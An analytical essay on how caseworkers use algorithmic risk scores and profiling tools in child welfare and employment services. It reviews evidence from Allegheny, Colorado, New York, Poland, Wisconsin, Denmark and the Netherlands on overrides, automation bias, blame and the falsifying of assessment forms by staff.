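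Suppose a teacher calls about a boy who often comes to school hungry. The caseworker who handles the call, known as the call screener, first checks whether the law requires an investigation, as it does for allegations of bodily injury or sexual abuse. The law does not require one for hunger, so the county may investigate the report or dismiss it. The screener can look up the family in the county's records on earlier reports, welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health, but these hold hundreds of items, too many for anyone to weigh systematically during each call.

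The program does this by joining the records of every child and adult connected with the report. In the original version, two statistical models, trained on reports from 2010 to 2014, made estimates for each child. One estimated the probability that the child would be living away from home after an investigation, and the other the probability that somebody would report the child again. The program turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases. The screen showed one number for the whole family:

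displayed score = the highest placement or re-referral score of any child

If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the default was to investigate the family, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report. Suppose the boy scores 12 for placement and 19 for re-referral, and his sister scores 9 and 14. The screen shows the highest score, 19, but the screener can dismiss the report without approval. If the boy's placement score were 18, the screen would still show 19, but the screener would need approval. Because the screen shows the highest score, each additional child also gives the family another chance of a high number.

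When a report scores above a threshold, the tool sets a default of screening it in, which a supervisor can cancel. For lower scores, the tool only supplies information. The county calls the default a "mandatory screen-in", but the name overstates how binding it is, because staff dismissed about a third of the reports that carried the label.

By May 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described the tool as estimating only the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The county was still using it then, for reports that the law allows it to dismiss. Removal is a better target than another call to the hotline, because a hostile neighbour can call repeatedly.

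The model is moderately good at ranking children by risk. Grimon and Mills cite an internal county figure of 0.72 on a standard measure of this ability. This means that a child whom the county later removed would have a higher score than one it did not remove about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Developers predict removal because agencies record it, whereas much abuse happens in private and never reaches a file. But a removal normally requires someone to report the family, a caseworker to investigate and a judge to agree. In simplified form:

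P(removal) = P(investigation) × P(removal after investigation)

Suppose that children in poor and rich families face the same danger. The agency investigates 60 per cent of the poor families and 20 per cent of the rich ones, because teachers, clinics and welfare offices see the poor families more often. If one in ten investigations in each group ends in removal, the removal rates are 6 and 2 per cent. A model trained on these records would rate the poor families as three times as risky, even though the danger is equal.

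Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, has similarly objected, in remarks that Defector quotes, that such predictions are self-fulfilling. If a caseworker mistakes a family's poverty for neglect and the family is still poor a year later, another caseworker may make the same mistake, and the model's designers will count the prediction as correct.

The developers chose removal as the outcome to predict because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's own data, although caseworkers and judges have some discretion over it. They and other researchers have also compared scores with hospital records, which the agency does not produce. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, across racial groups, sexes and income levels. This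 is good evidence against the claim that the score predicts only the agency's own behaviour. But the visits include avoidable emergencies such as some asthma attacks, which poor children may have more often for reasons other than neglect. The score is therefore informative about children's wellbeing, but it doesn't separate bad parenting from hardship.

Allegheny County also had outside researchers examine the tool. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill wrote an ethical analysis before the launch and that an independent evaluation followed. But in practice, the main protection against a misleading score is a caseworker who notices that it does not fit the family.

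### Did workers follow miscalculated scores?

A fault in the Allegheny software let researchers test this protection using errors that would have been unethical to create deliberately. Some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screens showed scores that differed from those the model would have produced with the right data. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 and compared them with the scores on the screen and the workers' decisions.

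Among families with the same displayed score, call screeners were more likely to investigate those whose correct score was higher, so they were not following the screen blindly. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. Of the families investigated, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The screeners' extra suspicion therefore matched what investigators later concluded.

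Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that had it only because of the fault, so they corrected only some of the false alarms. Some of the wrongly labelled families would have been investigated anyway, so the figures cannot show how many investigations the error caused.

The tool changed which reports workers investigated. The overall share stayed at about 45 per cent after the launch, but among reports whose correct score met the threshold for the default, it rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Screeners took the tool into account but did not always follow it.

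These workers had advantages that workers elsewhere may not have. They heard the call and could search the family's records themselves, so they could see an earlier report that the program had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether recruits who have always worked with a score would do as well.

The study also tests only one kind of error, showing that workers can notice when the program has used the wrong facts. It treats the recalculated score as correct, although that score comes from the same model with the same weights, so it does not show whether workers would notice if the model gave too much weight to accurate facts.

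### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked whether workers narrowed or widened the racial disparities that Allegheny's scores would have produced alone. After they had written the paper, the county told them their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the corrected data. The table shows the corrected figures and ratios calculated from them. Its last row treats the mandatory label as if it were the only rule.

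| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Algorithm alone, all high-risk scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Algorithm alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 | 1.56 |

When workers used the tool, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 17.9 if the county had investigated every child with a high-risk score. This comparison somewhat favours the workers, because they investigated about 47 per cent of these children and that rule would have investigated about 59 per cent. But the disparity would also have been larger under a stricter threshold. If the county had investigated only children with the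 mandatory label, Black children would have been 56 per cent more likely than white children to face an investigation, compared with 16 per cent under the workers. The finding that workers reduced the disparity in the scores therefore seems sound.

This evidence is limited, however, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone, and the gap in workers' decisions was almost as large before the tool as after it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also saw little change over a shorter period. By contrast, Rittenhouse and co-authors (2026) used the launch of the tool to estimate its effect and found that it reduced Black–white disparities in both investigations and removals. Their analysis of errors suggests that children of both races benefited. These results are compatible, since a tool can help workers narrow a gap even if its scores alone would produce a wider one.

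Some workers discounted facts they thought were out of date. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, quotes one who saw no connection between a prison term ten years ago and the current report. If Black parents are more likely to have old convictions, ignoring them will narrow the racial gap in decisions, whether or not the worker is thinking about race.

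The correction also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original data, the algorithm alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children, and workers using the tool were right for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the algorithm scored 48.4 per cent and the workers 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure is doubtful anyway, because an investigation can itself lead to the removal that makes a prediction count as correct, and because call screeners are deciding whether someone should visit the family now, not predicting removal.

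In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the Allegheny screeners at work to learn how they thought about the score. How much the screeners relied on it depended on what else they knew about the family, what they believed the tool could do, and how much pressure they felt from the organisation. They also knew that the score predicted something different from what they had to decide.

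The workers' employer had told them little about how the tool worked. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a paper on foster care tools in Wisconsin that summarises these findings, the workers thought the tool unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and they made a collaborative game of working out how it behaved. Staff who guess at scores together may learn something about the model, but they can also teach each other wrong ideas about how it works. Interviews reveal such reasoning better than case records do, but they cannot show how often it changed a decision.

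### A randomised trial with hospital records

Most early evidence came from the agencies' own records. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, the independent evaluation in Allegheny, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) tested whether screeners' decisions had become more accurate. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision to dismiss as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on what callers and caseworkers do, so neither shows directly whether a child came to harm.

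Grimon and Mills therefore used hospital records. They ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with a score similar to Allegheny's. The teams that review reports could see the score for a random selection of households but not for the others. A family kept the same status if someone reported it again, so the comparison group stayed without scores throughout the trial.

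Each team had about five members. They heard an account of the call, someone looked up the score, and they discussed the case until they agreed. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it. The model used several hundred facts about a family's past but nothing about the new allegation. The developers had trained it to predict removal within two years, which happened to 48 per cent of children with the highest score, 20.

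The trainers gave the teams examples of when they should not follow the score. State law requires an investigation if someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has a low score and no history with the agency. A child with a long history may have a high score, but the team should dismiss the new report if it does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them.

The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, urgent admissions and drug-related visits. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13 (p = 0.068). If the tool had no effect, a difference in injury admissions at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

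Grimon and Mills emphasise the injury figure, but the results for injuries and the other five kinds of visit are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The index combining all six only just meets that threshold. The researchers chose the six measures before the trial but not the way of combining them, which matters when a result is this close to the threshold. However, all six estimates point towards less harm, and other ways of combining them give broadly similar results. The number of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index fell by 60 per cent, although the researchers had not planned that test in advance either. The tool probably prevented some harm, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect or none.

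The teams seem to have achieved this by becoming better at choosing among families. They were not obeying the score, since they investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without it, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The children they dismissed when they could see the score later suffered less harm than those dismissed without it. Chance had decided which families got a score, so the two groups faced similar danger at the start, and the agency did not investigate the children it dismissed. This suggests that the teams with the tool were better at judging which families to leave alone, although this result also falls short of the 5 per cent threshold. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent.

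The meeting notes offer a possible explanation. Teams that could see the score mentioned siblings and custody more often, and they more often used words that separate past events from present ones. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of adding up a family's history, so they could consider what had changed. For example, a high score may come from reports that an investigator examined last winter, in which case another visit adds little. A family with a middling score may need a visit urgently because a violent father has just moved back.

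This explanation fits the finding that the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with long discussions or notes that expressed uncertainty. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding teams to discuss the family's history.

An agency that judged the tool by how often workers followed it would have missed the improvement, and might then have forced workers to investigate every family with a high score. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had chosen the same number of families to investigate. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have done no better than they did when workers used the tool, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

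They also looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams dismissed. These children's later harm index averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams could not see the score, and about 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.070). A default like Allegheny's might therefore have helped the teams without the tool, but would have added little for those using it well. An agency whose workers ignore very high scores could still have good reason to set such a default.

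The trial's findings on race are weaker. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with such scores, and with the tool the rates were similar. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. In earlier drafts, Grimon and Mills also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups of children, but they later found an error in their statistical calculation and now say the reduction is not statistically significant.

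The trial is also part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. This does not justify dismissing the results, and the hospital data came from outside the agency, but independent researchers should repeat the trial.

### What caseworkers said about surprising scores

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports and could see a score based on 460 facts for a random subset of them.

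When the score matched their view, team members accepted it without question. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed how likely a child with each score was to be removed, from less than 5 per cent for scores below 9 to 35 per cent for a score of 20. Nobody discussed those percentages, although they are clearer than a score out of 20.

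When the score contradicted their view, workers usually looked for faults in the tool. In one guessing game, a caseworker predicted a score of 8, learned it was 15, and decided to stick with 8. Team members said the model relied too much on old events, gave alcohol too much weight or lacked context. In one case, they thought a score was too high because the earlier allegations concerned a parent the child did not stay with overnight.

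Some of these objections were sound, because the model had no information about the new report. Others were mistaken. Caseworkers sometimes attributed a score to a parent's criminal record, which this tool, unlike Allegheny's, did not use. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what data the tool used. Caseworkers who don't know what a score is based on can't give it the right weight or explain convincingly why they reject it.

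Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to dismiss a report of physical abuse but took the ambiguous evidence of cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert colleagues already working with the child to a new allegation of sexual abuse. Both changes increased the agency's involvement. Across all the reports, the score was not significantly associated with the team's decision.

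The tool may still have been useful despite the lack of association, because the Colorado trial found a similarly flat relationship alongside signs of better decisions. But the transcripts point to a weakness, because if caseworkers question a score only when it differs from their own judgment, it will seldom correct a mistake they feel confident about.

The two counties also used the score at different times. In the trial, teams saw it before they discussed what to do. In Douglas County, they were supposed to form a view before looking at it. This order protects their judgement from automation bias, but it also means they already have a position to defend when they see the score. The difference in timing may partly explain why discussions changed in the trial while so few decisions changed in Douglas County. Neither study randomised the order, so differences in staff or training could also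 be responsible. Agencies could test this cheaply by showing some teams the score before the discussion and others after it.

Eiermann and colleagues caution that they studied one county in the tool's early months and that caseworkers knew they were being filmed. A larger trial in Douglas County included too few children to detect effects on later outcomes, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. Grimon and Mills's trial took place in an unusual county. Its population was 92 per cent white, its median income was about 15 per cent above the national average, and it investigated 30 per cent of reports, compared with 50 per cent nationally. Teams there made decisions with a supervisor in the room, and a lone call screener with a long queue might use the same score differently.

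### New York City's models and the federal grants

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used predictive models since 2018 and now has six. Defector reports, in a strongly critical article that draws on an investigation by the news site The Markup, that the original model uses 279 variables to give families a risk score. The developers trained it on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Severe harm is closer to what the agency wants to prevent than the removal of a child from home is. But severe harm is rare, so there are few examples to train a model on, and the agency can still count only the harm that someone discovers.

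The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, whether a parent was abused as a child, and how the family manages its money. Earlier contact with the agency also counts, even if investigators found no abuse or neglect. Such facts may help to predict harm even though they are nobody's fault. Parents have a strong reason to object to a score that rises because of their address when a high score brings closer scrutiny from an agency that can take children away. This would be less of a problem if a high score brought only an offer of help.

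The agency's own technical audit found substantial variation between racial and ethnic groups, which the agency attributes partly to real differences between the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases". Black and Latino families accounted for 82 per cent of its investigations in 2024, although Black and Latino people make up 48 per cent of the city's population. Defector points out that such disparities existed before the models and still exist. This counts against any claim that the models have removed the disparities, but it is not evidence that the models made them worse.

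City law requires the agency to publish information about its algorithms every year, but Defector reports that the disclosures do not describe the training data in detail or explain exactly how caseworkers use the results. The agency says public oversight is unnecessary because the models only help staff decide which cases to review first and do not make final decisions. It receives more than 65,000 hotline calls a year and argues that predictions can help it use its staff better.

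That is a reasonable argument for having a model, but a weak one for keeping its details from the public, since the order of a queue can decide which families get attention. The evidence from Pennsylvania and Colorado exists because agencies gave researchers scores, decisions and notes. Allegheny County also let them study an error in its software. Without similar access in New York, outsiders cannot find out whether caseworkers there catch the model's mistakes or repeat them.

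More agencies may soon face these choices. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites an American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021. The federal government is now offering grants for such projects under notice HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an article by the technology company CAI, puts the total at $6 million and expects awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, enough for 10 to 15 projects. CAI thinks the government has learned from the early adopters, but the company works in this market and could benefit from the grants.

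The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year to maintain after that. If a new tool cost about the same, even the smallest grant would leave more than $100,000 for training and evaluation. On its own, a small county still could not measure an effect on injuries, because a trial with 4,681 children could only just detect one. Several counties would have to run the same trial and combine their results.

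## How judgement narrows when a worker still signs the decision

Child protection teams in Pennsylvania and Colorado questioned their risk scores and often rejected them. Job centre clerks in Poland could also reject the categories a program assigned to unemployed people, but they hardly ever did. They more likely held back because disagreeing took time and exposed them to blame than because their tool was better, as the evidence suggests it wasn't. Several such pressures can lead a caseworker to sign decisions that a tool has in effect made, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

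### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Poland's government introduced profiling in 2014 because its job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, could not help everyone. The program used 24 pieces of information about each person, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. A clerk collected eight of them at registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. The rest came from an interview at the computer. The clerk asked questions that sounded open but had to match each answer to an option on a list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 options. Each entry scored between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The final score put the person in one of three profiles.

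| Profile | Typical members | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Well-qualified people likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Little, though some could get training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | People who lacked skills or education but seemed promising | About two-thirds | Most of the job centres' resources |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness, disability or addiction | About 30% | Very little in practice |

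A person in the third profile had little chance of getting onto a programme. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, so their main protection was a clerk who noticed that it was wrong.

The government originally meant the program to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse each profile. But the labour ministry also wanted job centres to make decisions more uniformly, and clerks had reason to doubt that the ministry would welcome many refusals. Niklas, a legal scholar, found that the rules made profiles difficult to change.

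Early statistics showed that clerks overrode the program in just under one in a hundred cases. Putri and Syahrina give a compatible but less precise figure of fewer than 4 per cent. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff most often accepted the program's result because they did not have time to consider the decision in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override.

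A low override rate could also mean that clerks agreed with the program, but this is hard to believe in Poland. Clerks there let about 99 per cent of its results stand, although in an official evaluation 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. This does not prove that clerks accepted profiles they believed to be wrong, because the evaluation recorded the views of offices, not individual clerks, and some offices may have found profiling useless because it only confirmed what they already knew. Together with the reasons staff gave, though, the evaluation strongly suggests that many of them had stopped asking whether a profile was right.

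Offices also used the program differently. In many, the computer effectively decided. In others, clerks treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. Since all the offices had the same program, these differences must have come from something else, such as local management or the clerks' own habits. Earlier research had mostly explained over-reliance on machines by the limits of human attention and reasoning. *How Context Matters*, a July 2025 study of the Polish staff, also identifies influences from policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology.

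The system ended for a different reason, a 2018 Constitutional Court ruling that parliament, not the government, should have laid down which data the program could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019. The national audit office had also found the system ineffective, and potentially discriminatory because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to land in the third profile. Mazur later compared the program with the law behind it and found discrepancies that reflected political choices and went far beyond what adapting a law for a computer requires. So a clerk who accepted a profile to stay out of trouble may not have been applying the law that parliament had passed.

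### What it costs to disagree

A simple inequality shows how the pressures on a caseworker add up. If she thinks an output is wrong, she will override it when

b > t + r + f

Here b is the good she expects the override to do, weighted by how much she cares about it; t is the time it takes; r is the work of justifying it; and f is the extra blame she risks by overriding instead of accepting. As t, r and f rise, she will override only the most glaring errors.

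Lack of time is the best-supported explanation for why workers accept a system's results. Polish staff gave it as their main reason for accepting profiles. In Wisconsin, caseworkers who assess foster children are supposed to interview teachers and other people in the child's life, but staff told researchers that high caseloads left time only for the foster parents. A caseworker who has heard only from the foster parents has little basis for challenging a result. These are staff members' own accounts, and the evidence would be stronger if an agency had reduced some caseloads at random and counted the overrides. But staff in different countries and services describe the same problem, and checking a profile properly seems to require time to think about it.

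Staff at the Wisconsin agency preferred another tool, 7ei, which they used to discuss how trauma had affected a child and to score seven areas of the child's life. Planning meetings for new cases lasted 90 minutes, and one trained member handled the scoring so that the others could talk freely. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* credits these meetings with giving staff the time to use the tool well, and warns that busy workers in high-stakes jobs may treat any tool as a safe default. However, time was not the only difference between the tools, since 7ei did not determine anyone's pay.

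Many agencies ask caseworkers for reasons only when they disagree with a recommendation, as Sweden's employment service does for some changes, so accepting it takes less time. If writing a reason takes five minutes, disagreeing with every recommendation would take an hour a day for an adviser who sees twelve people.

It is hard to tell how much paperwork and approval procedures alone discourage overrides. Swedish advisers and Allegheny County's call screeners still departed from their tools far more often than Polish clerks did, so these procedures need not push overrides down to the Polish level. They probably discourage overrides more when staff are short of time, but that is an inference, since none of these agencies compared the same caseworkers with and without the requirement. An agency could test the effect by asking caseworkers to write a sentence explaining their decision in a random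 sample of cases where they agree with the tool.

Fear of blame can make a caseworker follow a tool even when her own judgement is better. Suppose that she and the tool disagree in 100 cases. If she overrides it, 10 decisions will turn out badly, and if she accepts its output, 20 will. But her managers blame her five times as severely for a bad override, because the file shows that she rejected a warning:

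blame for overriding = 10 × 5 = 50

blame for accepting = 20 × 1 = 20

Accepting the output is safer for her, although it doubles the number of bad decisions. The figures are invented, but the Polish clerks described the same fear. A caseworker is also likely to be blamed more for wrongly dismissing a high score than for wrongly acting on one. If a child is badly hurt after she dismissed a high score, an inquiry will find the score, whereas nobody outside the family may ever ask about a needless investigation. Fear of blame should therefore make caseworkers defer to warnings more than to reassurance. In Douglas County, Colorado, the only two decisions that changed after a high score both increased the agency's involvement, which fits this prediction, but two decisions are far too few to confirm it.

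When a decision causes harm, the agency may face less blame than the caseworker who signed it. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight can let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for harm that an algorithm causes. If an agency buys a poor tool, gives caseworkers no time to check it and points to their signatures when something goes wrong, it has used their discretion mainly to protect itself.

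Managers may add to the fear by tracking when workers override a tool. Australia's health department, for example, planned to raise unapproved overrides with home care assessors' employers. It is plausible that counting overrides suppresses them, but this is conjecture for now, because there is little evidence about how much it changes behaviour. Polish clerks worried that someone might question a particular decision, not that they would exceed a quota. In Wisconsin, two data specialists said that caseworkers' annual appraisals depended partly on submitting assessments on time, which rewards speed but does not directly penalise disagreement. Agencies need the counts to find faults in a tool, and they could collect them by office instead of by worker.

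### How a care assessment came to set foster parents' pay

Caseworkers may also follow a tool because its form has no place to record what they know, as happened with the CANS assessment in Wisconsin. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child welfare agency that serves about 900 families, where they observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, which shares two authors with that paper, draws on 80 meetings over two years and 20 interviews in the same child welfare system. The papers are best read as one body of evidence, since their sites and interviewees are so similar.

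The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) form has 104 items in eight areas. Its designers meant it to help people communicate, not to measure or predict anything. A team would discuss a child and use the completed form to record its conclusions, share them with others and plan the child's care.

The state later used the same answers to calculate which mental health services a child should get, which of five levels of foster home the child needed, and how much to pay the foster parents. Tying pay to the answers was sensible, because a child with severe problems takes more time and energy, and the state needed some standard for paying people who take on that work. Caseworkers fill in the form within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months.

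The formula creates a perverse incentive. If foster parents take a boy to therapy, help him make friends and calm him down, his needs score falls at the next assessment, and so does their pay. One supervisor said that some of the most committed foster parents got half as much as others who put in no effort.

The form also covers only the previous 30 days. One consultant described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays, when one of the foster parents had to give up work to provide full-time care. The form has no field for a predictable crisis, so staff raised the scores in advance. It also has no place to record what sets off a child's outbursts or the quality of the child's relationships. A therapist added that children often behave worse when they start therapy because they are facing their trauma for the first time. Anyone who compared only the scores could conclude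 that the therapy was failing.

Caseworkers could not change the payment once the program had calculated it, so they changed the answers it was based on. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* gives three reasons. They wanted to keep a child in a stable home when the foster parents might otherwise give up. They thought the basic rate was too low to cover the work. And some foster parents pressed them for more money. A supervisor explained that a couple who had received $1,500 for one child would see this as their standard rate and demand it for the next, whatever that child needed.

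Staff sometimes falsified answers for non-financial reasons. If the program recommended a residential centre and the centres were full, staff changed the scores to match a group home or foster home that had a place. The child then went to a home badly equipped to help, but the placement looked suitable in the record.

Caseworkers had to do extra work to make an unworkable system function, which the researchers call repair work. They had to negotiate a rate with the foster parents, work out which symptoms would produce it, and enter scores that would not attract attention. Experienced staff taught newcomers how to do this. The agency had trained and certified all its caseworkers to complete CANS, but not to handle the conflicts that arose once it determined pay. Seventeen of the 20 people whom Saxena and colleagues interviewed readily called CANS the "rate-setting tool". The program also sent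 some children to services they did not need, because their symptoms had been exaggerated.

Caseworkers often used this discretion to protect children, but nobody could hold them to account for it. In an open override, a caseworker might record that the agency had raised a payment by $300 because the foster parents would otherwise give the child up. A manager could question that reason, other families could ask for the same treatment, and the state could learn that its rates were too low. A caseworker who gives false answers records only that the child is more disturbed than he is. The increase then depends on whether the caseworker knows which answers to change and how hard the foster parents push. The false symptoms in the child's file may mislead the next therapist, and policymakers who look at the data will see children with greater needs, when the real problem is a shortage of foster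 homes.

The evidence that the form left out important facts is strong, since staff gave detailed examples and the researchers watched many of the discussions. But only two of the 20 interviewees in the later paper were case managers, who usually deal with foster parents, while most were supervisors and consultants. The earlier paper's percentages also do not always match its head counts. For example, it gives both 16 and 18 out of 20 as 80 per cent. More importantly, adjusting the answers was clearly a familiar practice, but its scale is unknown because neither paper reports how many scores staff changed or how much money this moved.

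### What Danish caseworkers wanted from a tool

Caseworkers do not always see a tool as a threat to their judgement. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) asked Danish caseworkers how they would like AI to help them place people in jobs. Between 35 and 40 came to a workshop in October 2019, and about ten of them had worked in job centres. In groups, they discussed a fictional 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression, then voted individually on four decisions.

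| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Start an internship gently | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move to a less demanding internship because of health | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Caseworkers wanted advice partly because it would help them win arguments. Job centres pay doctors for medical reports, and a manager has to approve the cost, so a recommendation from a program could strengthen a caseworker's request. It could also help her persuade a jobseeker that an internship had worked for people like him. But once managers expect a supporting recommendation, she may find it harder to get money for a report that the program does not recommend. Caseworkers could then lose discretion through a tool they had asked for, although the workshop did not test this.

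Nine caseworkers had been willing to let an algorithm request medical records by itself. But in the interviews that followed, other caseworkers explained that an unemployed person may take such a request as a sign of distrust, and that it can come too early for someone whom doctors are still diagnosing. Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, oversimplify their work when they think about it in the abstract. Agencies should therefore be careful about automating a decision just because staff have called it easy.

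One caseworker at the workshop imagined a program that would remind him that a jobseeker had failed to complete any of nine internships. He wanted the reminder but said it "should not be archived", because he was the specialist and the decision was his. He had a point, since advice that leaves no record is easier to reject. But without a record, the agency cannot check whether the advice is any good, and the jobseeker cannot find out what influenced the decision.

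Others worried that caseworkers would lose their skills. One compared the tool to satellite navigation, saying that people who rely on it never learn their way around a city. Some feared that caseworkers with up to 50 clients would take the easy answer and follow the tool without thinking. Another thought caseworkers would consult their colleagues less if a program gave them the same advice.

These fears are reasonable but conjectural, because Flügge and colleagues recorded what caseworkers expected and did not measure anyone's skill before and after using a tool. An agency could measure this by occasionally giving staff cases without the tool's output and tracking how well they decide. Staff turnover could also reduce skill at an agency even if no one forgets anything, since most case managers at the Wisconsin agency leave within two years and their replacements learn the job with the program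 already in place.

### Experiments on automation bias

Interviews cannot show whether people defer to algorithms as such, because workload, rules and managers also influence them. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands designed to isolate the effect. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of how a teacher would perform and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

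In three experiments, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants, people did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert. Three null results in samples of this size are good evidence against a large general tendency to trust algorithms more than experts, at least in this kind of task.

The experiments do not show that people weigh advice well, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice and participants could have trusted both too much. The experiments also left out most of the pressures on the Polish clerks, such as a queue outside the door and a supervisor who might ask why they had disagreed with the system. The results are therefore compatible with the low override rate in Poland, and they suggest that it more likely came from how the job centres worked than from a special trust in computers.

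The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. If caseworkers behave the same way, a human check will work worst for the people who most need it, because caseworkers will accept doubtful warnings about stereotyped families that they would question about other families.

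The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used a discriminatory algorithm to select cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but officials may also differ from the public for other reasons, such as training, and the experiment could not separate these explanations. Selective adherence is therefore a concern, but the evidence for it is mixed, since one experiment found it among participants who were not officials and the only experiment with officials did not.

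### When a language model writes the first draft

A score or category is separate from a caseworker's own view, so she can compare the two. A language model, which generates text, can influence her view while she is still forming it. Agencies have started to use these models to transcribe conversations, summarise files and draft assessments. AUTO-WELF (2025), a briefing from a European research project on automation in welfare, includes chatbots built on language models in its account of welfare automation. It notes that caseworkers must keep adapting to new systems while their organisations' demands on them also change.

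Suppose a social worker visits an 82-year-old man who tells her he is managing well. She notices unopened letters, an empty fridge and a bruise on his wrist that he covers with his sleeve. If she writes the note herself, she has to decide what the visit meant, and she will probably begin with the fridge and the bruise. A transcription tool records only the conversation, so its draft begins with his statement that he is managing. She can add the bruise, but she is then editing a draft that already describes him as coping.

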